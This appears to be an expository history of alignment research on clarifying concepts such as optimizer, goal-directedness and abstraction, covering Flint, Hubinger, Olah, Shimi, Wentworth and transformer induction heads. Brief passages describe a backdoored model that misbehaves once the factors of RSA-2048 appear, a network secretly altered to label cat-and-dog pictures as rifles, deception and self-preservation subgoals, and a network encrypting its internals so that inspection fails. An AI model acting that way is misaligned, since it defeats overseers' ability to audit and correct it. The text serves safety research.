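If the program starts from 1, the first step gives 1.004 and later steps approach 1.41421. If somebody overwrites *x* with 3 while it is running, it still reaches the same answer, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong result. The basin is wide, though not as wide as Flint says. Flint includes every number the computer can store, but a start at −1 leads to −√2.

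The definition also covers a team of builders, because they will replace a wall that somebody removes overnight. It excludes billiard balls in motion, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. It also excludes a satellite, which does not return to its old orbit after a push.

Flint treats optimization as something a whole system does, without singling out one part as the optimizer. A tree grows towards its full size even after somebody cuts it at the trunk, but no separate part steers the growth. In Filan's liver example, Flint counts the person and the surrounding economy together as an optimizing system for making money. Asking whether the liver is the optimizer is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

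On this account, optimization comes in degrees. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak optimizing system because a barrier will stop it. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers makes the system more robust.

One commenter objected that the definition requires a path through time. A program that finds the lowest point of a function in a single step, by solving an equation, has no path to disturb, yet it does the same job as gradient descent, which Flint counts as optimization.

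### The two definitions on four cases

In the essay, Flint classifies the bottle cap but not a thermostat or a chess program, so readers have to apply the definition to those themselves.

The bottle cap fails both tests because it runs no search, and a water molecule moved outside the bottle does not tend to return.

A house with a thermostat and a working boiler is an optimizing system in Flint's sense, because it returns to about 20 degrees from many starting temperatures and after someone temporarily opens a window. Yet the thermostat never compares alternatives, and a later post, *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, calls it a central counter-example to search.

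A chess program that examines possible moves and scores the resulting positions is an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Flint's definition applies to the program together with the board and the opponent. If the opponent is weak enough, the game moves towards a win for the program from many different positions, and it usually still does if somebody shifts a pawn halfway through. Against a stronger opponent it does not, so whether the system meets Flint's definition depends on the program's surroundings as well as the program.

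The last case is a network that plays well from memorized responses. No network could memorize a good reply to every chess position, but one could imagine a network that did so for endings with only a few pieces. It would force checkmate from any winning position it had memorized, whatever the opponent did. Within those endings, Flint's definition treats it the same as the searching program. Hubinger and colleagues would say it isn't an optimizer, even if somebody used search to find the moves it memorized.

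Flint also describes retargetability, which is whether a tiny physical change would give the system a different target while leaving it equally robust. Reversing the sign of the searching program's scores would make it look for ways to lose. Turning the thermostat's dial similarly changes its target. Retargeting the memorizing network would require changing its replies one by one.

| Case | Searches, using an explicit objective (Hubinger and colleagues) | Tends towards a target despite disturbance (Flint) | A tiny change gives it a new target (Flint's retargetability) |
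|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | Not applicable |
| House with a thermostat | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chess program that searches | Yes | Yes, if the opponent is weak enough | Yes |
| Network with memorized responses | No | Yes, in positions it has memorized | No |

The definitions disagree about the thermostat and the memorizing network, and the network matters more for alignment. It cannot work out a move in a position it never memorized, while the searching program can. Anyone worried about a system that finds its way around obstacles therefore has reason to ask whether it searches. People can test whether a system meets Flint's definition by disturbing it and watching what happens, but they learn only about the disturbances they try. Filan wanted a definition that people could apply without running a dangerous system.

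Search may not be the right dividing line either. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski distinguishes systems that compare many candidates from systems that simply act, as a thermostat does. Demski's example of a guided missile fits neither group well. The missile may track its target with a simple world model and calculate how to reach it, but if it uses a fixed formula, it compares no alternatives. It would then have no goal in the mesa-optimizer sense, although it pursues its target effectively. Hubinger and colleagues left open whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent, dangerous objectives that worried them.

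People soon applied "inner alignment" to any model that learned the wrong objective, whether or not it searched. In *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, Hubinger (2020) kept the term for mesa-optimizers and their internal objectives. He used "objective robustness" for whether the objective a model appears to pursue, judging by its behaviour, agrees with the one it was trained on. The behaviour of the agent that heads for red objects shows that it lacks objective robustness, but it can be inner misaligned only if it searches.

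None of this produced an agreed definition. Filan later wrote in a review of his own post that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed a definition that avoided his counterexamples and let people check a system without running it. *Defining optimization*, an undated web page from an agent-foundations group, still lists the definition among the group's core research problems. The group says that even a formal definition might not let anyone determine in practice whether a given system optimizes, so it is also looking for workable ways to do that.

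### Splitting a model into three parts

Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) describes a use for such methods. It considers how an overseer could make sure that a model never behaves unacceptably. The overseer could search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalize the model for it, but it cannot produce every such input. For example, a model might behave well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored. The overseer cannot present the factors during training, but somebody may publish them later. Hubinger concluded that the overseer needs to understand the model's internals.

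He proposed dividing the model into a world model, an optimization procedure and an objective. Developers would first design the network with a separate place for each part. Then they would inspect it to check, for example, that the whole world model was in its own place. They would also reward the network during training for being easy to inspect. If all this worked, the overseer could check directly whether the objective was the right one. It would only have to confirm that the other two parts did not favour one set of values over another.

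Hubinger acknowledges that the proposal rests on the conjecture that the most competitive models will carry out a highly coherent optimization process. If so, he argues, it should be possible to separate a model's objective from its other parts. But a capable model might instead rely on thousands of overlapping rules that mix facts about the world with preferences about what to do, leaving no separate objective to find. One commenter suspected that many ways of being intelligent do not separate into such parts. In case the conjecture was false, Hubinger's alternative was to train a model that only predicts, with no objective, and let people use its knowledge to make decisions.

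He thought the world model would be one of the easiest parts to extract, because one could look for the portions of the network with the greatest mutual information with the world. Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an activation *A* and some fact *W* about the world, it is

*I*(*A*; *W*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *w*) × log₂ [*p*(*a*, *w*) / (*p*(*a*) × *p*(*w*))]

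where the sum runs over every combination of values. Suppose it rains on half of all mornings. A neuron that is active on exactly the wet mornings carries 1 bit of information about rain. One that matches the weather 80% of the time, on wet and dry mornings alike, carries about 0.28 bits, and one that is active at random carries none.

This has a serious problem as a way of finding a world model, because processing an input cannot add information about the scene it came from. No layer of an ordinary network carries more information about the present scene than the raw input does, so a search for the greatest mutual information could pick out the camera image. This argument doesn't apply to lasting facts that the network holds in its weights, such as the capital of France, since those need not be in the input. But measuring mutual information with such facts requires specifying how the world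 might have been different, and with what probability, which Hubinger doesn't do. He presents the idea as a first step and recommends more research on what interpretable world models look like.

### Hubinger and Olah

Hubinger was well placed to connect the theorists with researchers studying real networks. AXRP (2021), Filan's podcast, introduced him as a MIRI research fellow and former OpenAI intern. Chris Olah led OpenAI's interpretability group, the Clarity team. In November 2019 Hubinger wrote up Olah's thinking in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), noting that hardly anyone had recorded it before. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) The essay is Hubinger's interpretation, but Olah called it "a pretty accurate description" of his views in a comment.

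Olah gave four reasons for expecting interpretability to help with safety, and Hubinger lists them in Olah's order of importance:

- Developers could audit a model before releasing it and start again if it had learned something dangerous. To practise, one member of the Clarity team would secretly alter a network, perhaps so that it labelled pictures containing both a cat and a dog as rifles, and another would try to find the change without looking at the network's mistakes.
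- Developers who understood why their models worked could design them deliberately instead of by trial and error.
- People could train a model on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer itself, though this might teach it to look right without being right.
- People could use a trained network as a "microscope". They would study what it had learned about the world and then act on that knowledge themselves, so nobody would need to build an AI agent. Olah doubted that this could compete with agents.

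The list does not include clarifying concepts such as "optimizer" or "goal". The microscope comes closest, since its purpose is to learn something new by looking inside a network, but Olah hoped to learn about the subject of the training data. Hubinger brought in the vocabulary of alignment theory. He noted, for example, that systems built as agents seem more prone to mesa-optimization, and that comparing versions of a model during training could help the overseer in his plan. He too wanted interpretability as a safeguard. He took the division into world model, search and objective as given and called for tools to check it, but he did not suggest that inspecting networks might show the division to be mistaken.

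Olah was unusually optimistic about how much of a neural network people could understand. He thought that, with enough effort, researchers could turn a network into something like readable code, though the code might be as long as the Linux kernel. He had found that more capable image classifiers often had clearer internal concepts than weaker ones, and he expected this trend to continue up to about human level.

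His team's work on vision circuits, published from March 2020, gave this view some support. The researchers studied individual neurons in an image classifier and the weights between them. In one case, a neuron that detects wheels feeds into a neuron that detects cars, and the connecting weights are positive towards the bottom of the image region, where a car's wheels would be. The network also detects left-facing and right-facing dogs separately, then combines the results.

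Filan was only partly persuaded. In a later review of Hubinger's essay, he acknowledged that the circuits work revealed something about the inside of a network, but he did not expect inspecting neurons and weights by hand to work for much larger systems. He also pointed out that Go programs had been stronger than any human for several years, and as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside them.

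The circuits work could not have tested the new definition of "optimizer" well. It showed that researchers could find features in a network that detect wheels, cars and dogs, and people already agree on what those are. The network was also an image classifier, and Hubinger and colleagues had used image classifiers as an example of systems that do not generally optimize. Later researchers looked for search and objectives in language models and in networks that play games.

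### MIRI after 2018

In December 2020, MIRI reported that the research directions it had begun in 2017, which aimed to find a more transparent alternative to gradient descent, had largely failed, meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as its main effort. MIRI had published so little of this work that outsiders could not tell why it had failed. Some of the older mathematical work on agents continued, and Garrabrant published new results in 2021.

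MIRI's leaders grew more pessimistic over the next few years. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. By then its leaders thought it very unlikely that alignment research, including their own, would succeed before somebody built smarter-than-human AI, and they wanted governments to agree to stop its development. MIRI's agent-foundations team left the institute later that year.

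## 2021: deconfusion as a general method, and the call for a measuring instrument

In 2021, while MIRI was losing confidence in its research, two people outside the institute broadened the idea of deconfusion. In June, Adam Shimi, who had written a doctoral thesis on the theory of distributed computing, argued that deconfusion was a general method that did not depend on MIRI's mathematics or choice of subjects. In December, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued that the field needed an instrument for finding abstract things, such as trees or agents, in physical systems and trained networks.

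### Shimi's definition

Adam Shimi (2021), in *Looking Deeper at Deconfusion*, defines deconfusion as dissolving a confusion by explaining its object through clearer and better understood ideas, "with an application in mind". He had noticed people using Soares's term both for fundamental research in general and for distillation, which means explaining existing results more simply. He excludes confusion that someone could resolve by reading an existing textbook.

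The kinds of confusion he includes are familiar from arguments about agents and goals. A person contradicts themselves, or has firm intuitions about only a few of the cases a concept should cover. Two people argue without finding exactly what they disagree about, which can easily happen with the thermostat. Or someone switches between two meanings of a word without noticing, as John Maxwell thought MIRI's writers did with "optimization".

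The application can be anything, including curiosity, so requiring one does not exclude any research. But it leads the researcher to seek a version of "goal" that helps with her purpose, rather than the essence of the idea, and she can then check whether that version helps. Shimi concludes that deconfusion is easier to test than most formal fundamental research, because one can ask whether a definition fits the original intuitions and whether it is useful for the application. He admits that people may disagree about both.

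Shimi describes three kinds of product. One is a handle, an explanation of the confusing concept that people can examine and use. A handle can be a formal definition, such as Alex Turner's mathematical definition of power-seeking, but also a program, a list of examples or a story. Shimi counts Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like", an account of how alignment might go wrong, as a handle.

A language is a set of concepts that people can use to build handles. Shimi's example is the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, which divided the alignment problem in a new way and partly defined the pieces. Using its terms "base objective" and "mesa-objective", people can say in one sentence what might be wrong with the agent that runs to red objects.

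A translation connects a confusing subject to a well-understood one. Shimi knew of no example in alignment, so he took one from computer science. Claude Shannon's master's thesis linked electrical circuits to Boolean logic. Two switches in a row pass current only if both are closed, which corresponds to "and", while two switches side by side correspond to "or". An engineer can therefore simplify a circuit with algebra. "(A and B) or (A and C)" takes four switches but is equivalent to "A and (B or C)", which takes three.

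Shimi thought researchers working on present-day machine learning needed deconfusion as much as theorists did, because their proposals also contained unclear ideas. Hubinger, for example, hoped that a property called myopia (roughly, optimizing only for the immediate result) would prevent a model from deceiving its developers. Several of Christiano's proposals needed an overseer that knows everything the model knows. Engineers can hardly build a myopic model or such an overseer, or test for either, without a clear account of what it is.

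But Shimi did not count interpretability itself as deconfusion. When Steven Byrnes asked him which good alignment research fell outside the term, he replied that interpretability might involve some deconfusion "to clarify what one searches for", but that the search itself was something else. He gave the work on circuits as an example. On this view, people first clarify a concept and then look for it in a network. Shimi did not discuss whether what they find might change the concept. In August 2021, *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* put deconfusion in the conceptual half of the field and experiments in the applied half. Shimi thought each half needed the other, but by his account the applied half was already far ahead in researchers, publications and prestige.

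The wider sense of the word caught on to some extent. The LessWrong forum's reference page *Deconfusion*, last edited in May 2026, gives the narrow meaning from MIRI's 2018 post and adds that the term applies to any domain.

### Does a clear concept need a formula?

Soares's best examples of deconfusion, infinity and logical induction, both ended in mathematics. Shimi had once concluded from MIRI's work that he needed very advanced mathematics to contribute to alignment, and people he mentored had the same impression. In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (August 2021), he warned them that the relief of having an equation can mislead. A researcher tired of vague argument writes down a definition, starts proving things about it, and forgets to check whether it captures her original idea.

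Most of Shimi's remedies involve delaying or doubting the formula. One is to assume a definition has failed and work out how. Another is to build several toy models that contradict one another, so nobody can simply adopt the first. Scott Garrabrant told Shimi that he deliberately kept his own ideas vague until they settled into a final form. Shimi also pointed out that most successful formalizations in alignment used fairly basic mathematics, such as graphs and elementary probability. He thought people trained in philosophy or social science probably needed the opposite advice, since many of them formalize too little.

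One commenter argued for a stricter standard, saying that anyone who has really stopped being confused about a concept should be able to formalize it with little further effort, so failure to do so is a warning sign. The formula might have no practical use, but writing it would test whether the person understood the concept as well as they thought. Shimi replied that alignment researchers had made good use of concepts such as deception without formal definitions, but he conceded that anyone who had totally deconfused a concept should be able to express it as a mathematical model or a program.

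After that concession, they disagreed mainly about whether partial clarity is worth having, and Shimi's argument is stronger. The distinction between inner and outer alignment helped people discuss trained models even though nobody had defined "search". But researchers can feel less confused without being so, and the stricter standard guards against this because other people can check a formula more easily than a feeling.

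### Goal-directedness, formalized too soon

Shimi had recently fallen into the trap himself. He wanted to clarify goal-directedness, partly because Rohin Shah had suggested that many arguments for AI risk apply only to systems that pursue goals, and that building competent systems without goals might avoid those risks. In *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* (2021), Shimi proposed to work from a system's complete behaviour, meaning what it would do in every environment. Researchers would eventually have to examine the system's internal structure, but he thought they should first know what property they were looking for.

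He treated a goal as a rule that picks out, for each environment, the states to reach. For any system and any such goal he then defined four numbers:

- *Complexity* is the length of the shortest program that specifies the goal.
- *Generalization* is how often the system reaches the goal across environments, with a deduction if random actions would reach it easily.
- *Efficiency* compares the number of steps the system takes with the number that the best possible policy would take.
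- *Explainability* is how well one can predict the system's actions by supposing that it pursues the goal, which is Dennett's intentional strategy in numerical form.

Wentworth objected to the formulas. Shimi's definition of explainability refers to a second, hypothetical system trained to pursue the goal, and to its action values *q*(*a*), which estimate how good each action is. The prediction error at each step was

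error = (best *q* − *q* of the action taken) / best *q*

Suppose two actions have values 10 and 8, and the system takes the one worth 8. The error is 2/10, or 0.2. Adding 90 to both values leaves the preferences unchanged, since the first action is still better by 2, but the error drops to 2/100, or 0.02. By the formula, the goal now explains the same behaviour ten times as well.

Wentworth argued more generally that if several formulas seem to fit an intuition equally well but give different answers, the researcher does not yet understand the intuition well enough to quantify it. Her formula is a proxy, and it will give wrong answers once somebody optimizes against it. Shimi agreed. He compared the arguments for a definition to a set of equations, and said he had been presenting one solution when there might be many.

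In *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness*, he also retracted his earlier argument against starting from the uses of the concept and listed four of them, each of which restricts what the word can mean. First, only goal-directed systems should be prone to subgoals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, which are useful for almost any goal. Second, the concept should cover competent but imperfect systems. AlphaGo does not play perfect Go, and an average chess player still tries to win. Third, goal-directedness should be enough to make the warnings of Hubinger and colleagues apply, even to systems that do not search, such as Demski's guided missile. Fourth, a system that acts only as its overseer would approve should count as less goal-directed than one that simply maximizes a quantity.

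This procedure is better because a proposed definition can now fail. For example, a definition that makes every competent program goal-directed fails the fourth requirement. One commenter on *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* recommended finding at least three such uses for any concept, as different as possible, and compared this to locating a point on a map from several directions. But the requirements themselves are open to dispute. Another commenter, replying to the four measures, preferred to call every AI agent goal-directed, arguing that people build agents to pursue goals, and expected Shimi's narrower usage to cause confusion.

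Shimi continued to define the concept by behaviour. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* he wrote that people really care about a range of possible behaviours, some of them dangerous. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues proposed another formal measure and gave algorithms for computing it. It is roughly how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming it is trying to achieve something than by assuming it acts at random. Critics have since found cases where the measure gives unintuitive results and others where nobody can compute it.

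### Wentworth's list of confusions

Wentworth wanted to apply words such as "goal" to systems that already exist. In *The Plan* (2021), he wrote that people were "fundamentally confused about agency and alignment", by which he meant that they did not know which questions to ask, which approximations would hold or what they could safely ignore. He gave examples:

- whether the bacterium *E. coli* is an agent, and what its world model and goals are if it is one
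- what human values are, and how one could calculate a person's values from a perfect scan of the brain and body
- how to tell whether one agent is trying to help another whose picture of the world is completely different
- whether a trained neural network contains smaller agents, and what they want
- how to extract the objective that a network has learned and compare it with the one used in training.

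The last two are about trained networks. One standard he set for success was a theory good enough to let someone examine such a network and state with confidence that it contains no agents.

Wentworth started from biology, where researchers describe *E. coli* as gathering information, modelling its surroundings and making decisions as it swims towards sugar. Yet their equations for this process contain no goals or world models, and as he told Filan in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), nobody knew how to get from the equations to the description. Neural networks presented the same difficulty. People had all the numbers and had intuitions about what the network was trying to do, but no mathematics connecting the two.

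Wentworth complained that MIRI had mostly asked how to design an agent with certain guarantees, and only secondarily what agents are. The program that searches for proofs before choosing a banknote makes sense for studying a possible AI design, but nobody trying to understand how *E. coli* makes decisions would start there. He made a similar point about MIRI's work on agents that copy themselves. MIRI had set the problem up as one proof system proving things about its successor, while he saw a simple model of evolution that one could extend with small mutations and then compare with real organisms. He added that MIRI was a varied place, that its theorists had begun to move in his direction since *Embedded Agency*, and that it was still the best organization for this kind of work.

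A few months earlier, in reply to Shimi's August post, Bensinger had said that MIRI's older agenda had always been about deconfusion, though MIRI had done "a terrible job of articulating this". He said its researchers had tried to sketch how to align an AI, had immediately run into puzzles about self-reference and alternatives, and had tried to resolve them. This contradicts Wentworth less than it first appears to. The puzzles were real confusions, but researchers found them by trying to design something, so they had less reason to check their answers against bacteria or markets.

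Wentworth gave an example of what such a check can reveal. Certain theorems suggest that if nobody can exploit a system by trading with it, the system must act as though it were maximizing a single utility function, a fixed scale of how much it values each outcome. A financial market is very hard to exploit, so he looked for its utility function and found a result in economics that rules one out. Suppose the traders in a market go from collectively holding 100 shares each of Apple and Google to holding 150 of each. They may then trade Apple for Google at one to one or at two to one, depending on which traders grew rich along the way. The market's preferences therefore depend on its history, which violates an unstated assumption of the theorems. He concluded that people who want to understand ideal agents should look at real ones and fix the theory when it doesn't match.

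### The thermometer

It was hard to know how to look for agents and their goals, because an agent has no physical edge separating it from its surroundings, and nothing seen under a microscope or in a printout of weights is labeled "goal". Wentworth regarded "agent" as an abstraction, like "tree", that leaves out most of the details of what it describes. He therefore thought a theory of abstraction would help with all the other questions. *The Plan* describes his aim as a "thermometer of abstraction", a device that would take a trained network or a simulated world and output its abstractions in a standard form.

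He compared the effect of such an instrument to that of the thermometer on thermodynamics. Researchers had only ad hoc methods for finding out whether a model has a concept of trees or of human values. The instrument would give them a number that meant the same thing for every system. He expected that reliable measurement would let researchers test several conceptual arguments by experiment.

Wentworth also intended the thermometer as a check on the theory. He argued that engineers could not reach alignment by repeated trial and error, because without a clear target they could not recognize an improvement. But he noted that failed attempts to build amplifiers had led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors, and he expected attempts to build a measuring device to help in the same way. He made practical success part of his definition of clarity, writing that "if the theory doesn't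 work in practice, then we're still confused". Logical induction would not meet this standard, because nobody can usefully run it.

Wentworth expected advanced AI in perhaps 10 to 15 years. He thought researchers would agree on alignment's questions and tools within about five years, and he put his chance of succeeding in time at better than even. He hoped to have efficient algorithms ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. In 2022 he also made a broader forecast about where the field would turn.

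### Natural abstraction

A thermometer of abstraction needs something definite to measure. Wentworth conjectured that it exists, and called this the natural abstraction hypothesis. As he explained it to Filan, the hypothesis has three parts: many kinds of mind that learn in this world arrive at roughly the same abstractions, these are mostly the ones that people use, and they mostly consist of the information about a thing that matters far away from it. If every learner instead divided up the world in its own arbitrary way, a reading of "tree" in a network would reflect only the researcher's choice of categories. Abel and colleagues later argued that the boundaries of agency are arbitrary in roughly this sense.

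A water bottle contains roughly 10²⁴ particles, but six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid. Somebody across the room can use these numbers and is unaffected by the exact vibration of each molecule.

Wentworth argued from how children learn words that something of the kind must be true. A baby can often learn "apple" from one or two examples. If pictures contain a million bits each, there are 2 to the power 2^1,000,000 ways to sort them into apples and everything else, so a learner with no preference among these would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled pictures. Babies must therefore begin with a strong leaning towards certain categories. This is a good argument that the leaning exists, but the leaning might come from the human brain rather than the structure of the world, in which case a neural network need not share it. Filan mentioned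 a finding that neural networks can memorize random pixels with random labels but take longer to do so than to learn real pictures, which suggests that they too find some categories easier to learn.

### The Telephone Theorem

The core result in Wentworth's mathematics of information at a distance was *The Telephone Theorem*, named after the game in which players whisper a message along a line. Suppose the message is "yes" or "no" and each player mishears it one time in ten. The first listener is right 90% of the time, the tenth about 55%, and the twentieth less than 51%, hardly better than a guess. Now suppose the message is a number, and players who mishear it are always off by an even number. The original number gradually becomes impossible to recover, but every player knows whether it was odd or even.

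According to the theorem, information that passes through enough stages either survives perfectly or disappears. For the players in the game Wentworth substitutes a series of nested boundaries around some part of the world, such as larger and larger spheres. Influences travel only between neighbouring places, so whatever gets from the centre to the third sphere has to pass through the first and second. If *M*₀ is the state at the centre and *Mₙ* is the state of the *n*th boundary, then in terms of mutual information

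*I*(*M*₀; *Mₙ*₊₁) ≤ *I*(*M*₀; *Mₙ*)

The amount of information about the centre can't increase from one boundary to the next or fall below zero, so it must level off. Wentworth identifies what remains with quantities that stay the same across boundaries. In a sealed box of gas, for instance, collisions soon scramble the molecules' positions, but the total energy does not change.

The mathematics is simple, and its first half nearly restates the fact that messages degrade. It describes only the limit and gives no rate, so it does not show how much information is lost at the distance of an apple on a table. The results can also depend on direction. Filan imagined a house with one antenna broadcasting *The Simpsons* and another broadcasting the residents' heart rates, and Wentworth agreed that boundaries drawn in each direction would pick out different information.

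### Natural latents

Wentworth and David Lorell later developed a version that copes better with approximation. According to *The Plan − 2025 Update*, it took up most of 2023 and 2024. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain data but that nobody observes directly. Divide the data into two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- *Mediation:* once one knows Λ, neither part helps to predict the other. In symbols, *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
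- *Redundancy:* one can work out Λ from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

If 1,000 flips of a coin with an unknown bias *p*, its probability of landing heads, are divided into two halves of 500, the share of heads in each half estimates *p* with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/500). For a coin that is close to fair, this is about 0.022, so the two halves give nearly the same estimate, and the bias meets the redundancy condition approximately. It meets the mediation condition exactly. Someone who sees 350 heads in the first half without knowing the bias should expect about 350 in the second, but if they already knew that the bias was 0.7, they would learn nothing about the second half from the first.

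Other summaries of the same flips fail at least one condition:

| Summary of the 1,000 flips | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | Yes | Yes, with a typical error of about 0.02 |
| The complete record of the first half | Yes | No, because the second half does not reveal it |
| The fact that it is a coin | No, because each half still helps to predict the other | Yes |
| The exact number of heads in all 1,000 flips | No, because the total and one half's count fix the other's | No, only with a typical error of about 16 heads |

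The main theorem concerns two learners, such as a statistician and a neural network, that have both studied the coin and now make the same predictions. The network has an internal summary Λ that meets the mediation condition, and the statistician has a summary Λ′ that meets the redundancy condition. Given Λ, the first half of the flips carries no information about the second, but each half reveals Λ′. If Λ′ could still vary once Λ was known, the first half would carry information about the second, namely the value of Λ′. The network's summary therefore determines the statistician's. If both summaries meet both conditions, each determines the other, even if they look different.

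The result also holds approximately. Write *H*(*A* | *B*) for the number of bits of uncertainty about *A* that remain after one learns *B*. Then

*H*(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ *I*(*X*₁; *X*₂ | Λ) + *H*(Λ′ | *X*₁) + *H*(Λ′ | *X*₂)

The three terms on the right measure how far the summaries fall short of the two conditions. If the halves still share 0.1 bits of information given the network's summary, and each half leaves 0.2 bits of doubt about the statistician's, then the network's summary leaves at most 0.5 bits of doubt about the statistician's. (A bias has to be rounded for this calculation, because no number of flips can settle every decimal place.)

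The theorem gives "two minds share a concept" a definite meaning in one class of cases, along with conditions under which it must be true. But it assumes that the two learners already agree in their predictions and that somebody has chosen how to divide up the data. It also doesn't establish which things in the world have natural latents, which leaves open whether "tree" and "agent" qualify.

The theorem also does not guarantee that anyone can read the shared concept off the network. Wentworth pointed out to Filan that a system could behave perfectly while encrypting everything on the way in and decrypting it on the way out, with apparent noise in between. Mathematically, the noise would still determine the coin's bias. Wentworth expected training to favour more orderly solutions, because gradient descent tends to find ones that keep working after small changes to the weights or the data.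 He called the arguments for this informal, and a proof was one of his planned next steps.

Attempts to apply the theory to networks have gone less well than the mathematics. Wentworth had some early success with a small network that generates handwritten digits, where he was content to make any part of the picture move naturally. From late 2023, he and Lorell spent three or four months on an image editor that would let people change natural latents inside a larger image generator, for example to move one person's head. It did not work very well, and they learned so little from the failure that they came to regard the project as a major mistake. By the standard Wentworth set in 2021, abstraction was still a confused concept at the end of 2024. In his December 2025 update, he still put foundational theory first.

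## 2021 to 2022: the case for clarifying concepts by looking inside networks

In 2021 Shimi did not count interpretability as deconfusion, and Wentworth was asking for an instrument that did not yet exist. Over the next year or so, a few researchers argued that people could clarify concepts such as "goal" by examining trained networks. Their argument would have been hard to take seriously without some evidence that people could work out what a language model does internally. Much of the early evidence came from Anthropic, the AI company where Olah worked by then.

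### Reading a small transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Every layer adds something to these lists, and the network predicts the next token from the most recent token's list. Attention heads carry information from one token's list to another's. In December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which examined transformers with at most two layers, whose layers contained only attention heads. They left out the layers of ordinary neurons, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights, because they had made much less progress in understanding them.

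They rewrote the calculation so that it separates where a head gets its information from what it does with it. If *xⱼ* is the list for token *j*, the head adds this to the list for token *i*:

Σⱼ *Aᵢⱼ* × (*W* *xⱼ*)

The weights *Aᵢⱼ* are positive numbers that add up to 1, and they set how much token *i* receives from each token *j*. Each weight depends on how well a "query" computed from token *i* matches a "key" computed from token *j*. The matrix *W* sets what the head passes on.

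A transformer with no layers can use only the present token, so it can learn only which tokens tend to follow others, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With one layer, it can also use an earlier word. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier, a head can make "mind" more likely after "in" and "bay" more likely after "at". But because the head calculates which earlier word to attend to separately from how that word affects the prediction, it must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in the weights, so they could explain some odd predictions that would have been baffling from the outputs alone.

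"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" concluded that whether the one-layer model was fully understood depends on what one means by "fully understood". No mystery about the model's algorithm remained, but the table describing what a single attention head passes on has about 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to keep in mind.

### An induction head, step by step

With two layers, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. Suppose a model is given "blue fox ran blue" and has to predict the next word.

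1. A head in the first layer copies information from each token to the one after it. The list for "fox" now records that "blue" came just before.
2. At the second "blue", a head in the second layer computes a query that matches any token with "blue" before it. Say that "fox" gets a matching score of 4 and the other three tokens get 0.
3. The network turns the scores into weights by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The weight on "fox" is *e*⁴ / (*e*⁴ + 3), or about 0.95.
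4. The head copies mostly from "fox", which makes "fox" more likely as the next word.

Elhage and colleagues called the second head an induction head. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the head makes B more likely when A appears again. To test this account, they gave the model a random string of tokens and repeated it. The heads still picked out the right earlier token, even though knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with random tokens.

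### What "in-context learning" came to mean

Language models get better at predicting a text as they read more of it, although their weights do not change. Researchers called this in-context learning, but used the phrase in at least two ways. Some meant that a model could pick up a task, such as translation, from a few examples in the prompt. Others meant that the loss is lower for later tokens than for earlier ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) adopted the second meaning and measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th.

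Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning by how much lower each model's loss was late in a text than early on. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads appeared in the same short period. One-layer models, which can't form them, showed no such jump. Olsson and colleagues then changed the design so that each key could include information from the preceding token, which lets a single layer form induction heads, and the one-layer models improved as well. When they removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, nearly all of the in-context learning disappeared.

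On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys" once induction heads had formed. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter". This mistake is also consistent with induction heads repeating earlier patterns, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The evidence was weaker for larger models, with up to 13 billion weights, because Olsson and colleagues had no removal experiments for them and only about 15 snapshots of each during training. They acknowledged that another change at the same time, such as the network learning to combine its layers in general, could have produced both the induction heads and the improvement. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later provided some of the missing removal evidence, using an artificial sequence-learning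 task. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse without them but still beat chance, so it probably had some other way to learn the sequences. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

"Induction head" is a good example of what Shimi called a handle, because other researchers could use the concept in their own reasoning. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) used a simplified task and a modified transformer to prove that training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights. They also found that the time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the text's length.

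It is less clear that looking inside the network clarified "in-context learning" itself. Before they began, Olsson and colleagues chose to define it as falling loss rather than as learning a task from a few examples, because falling loss was more general and easier to measure. They then found a mechanism for falling loss. They also gave examples of the same heads doing more abstract pattern-matching, but the link with learning a task from a few examples remained looser.

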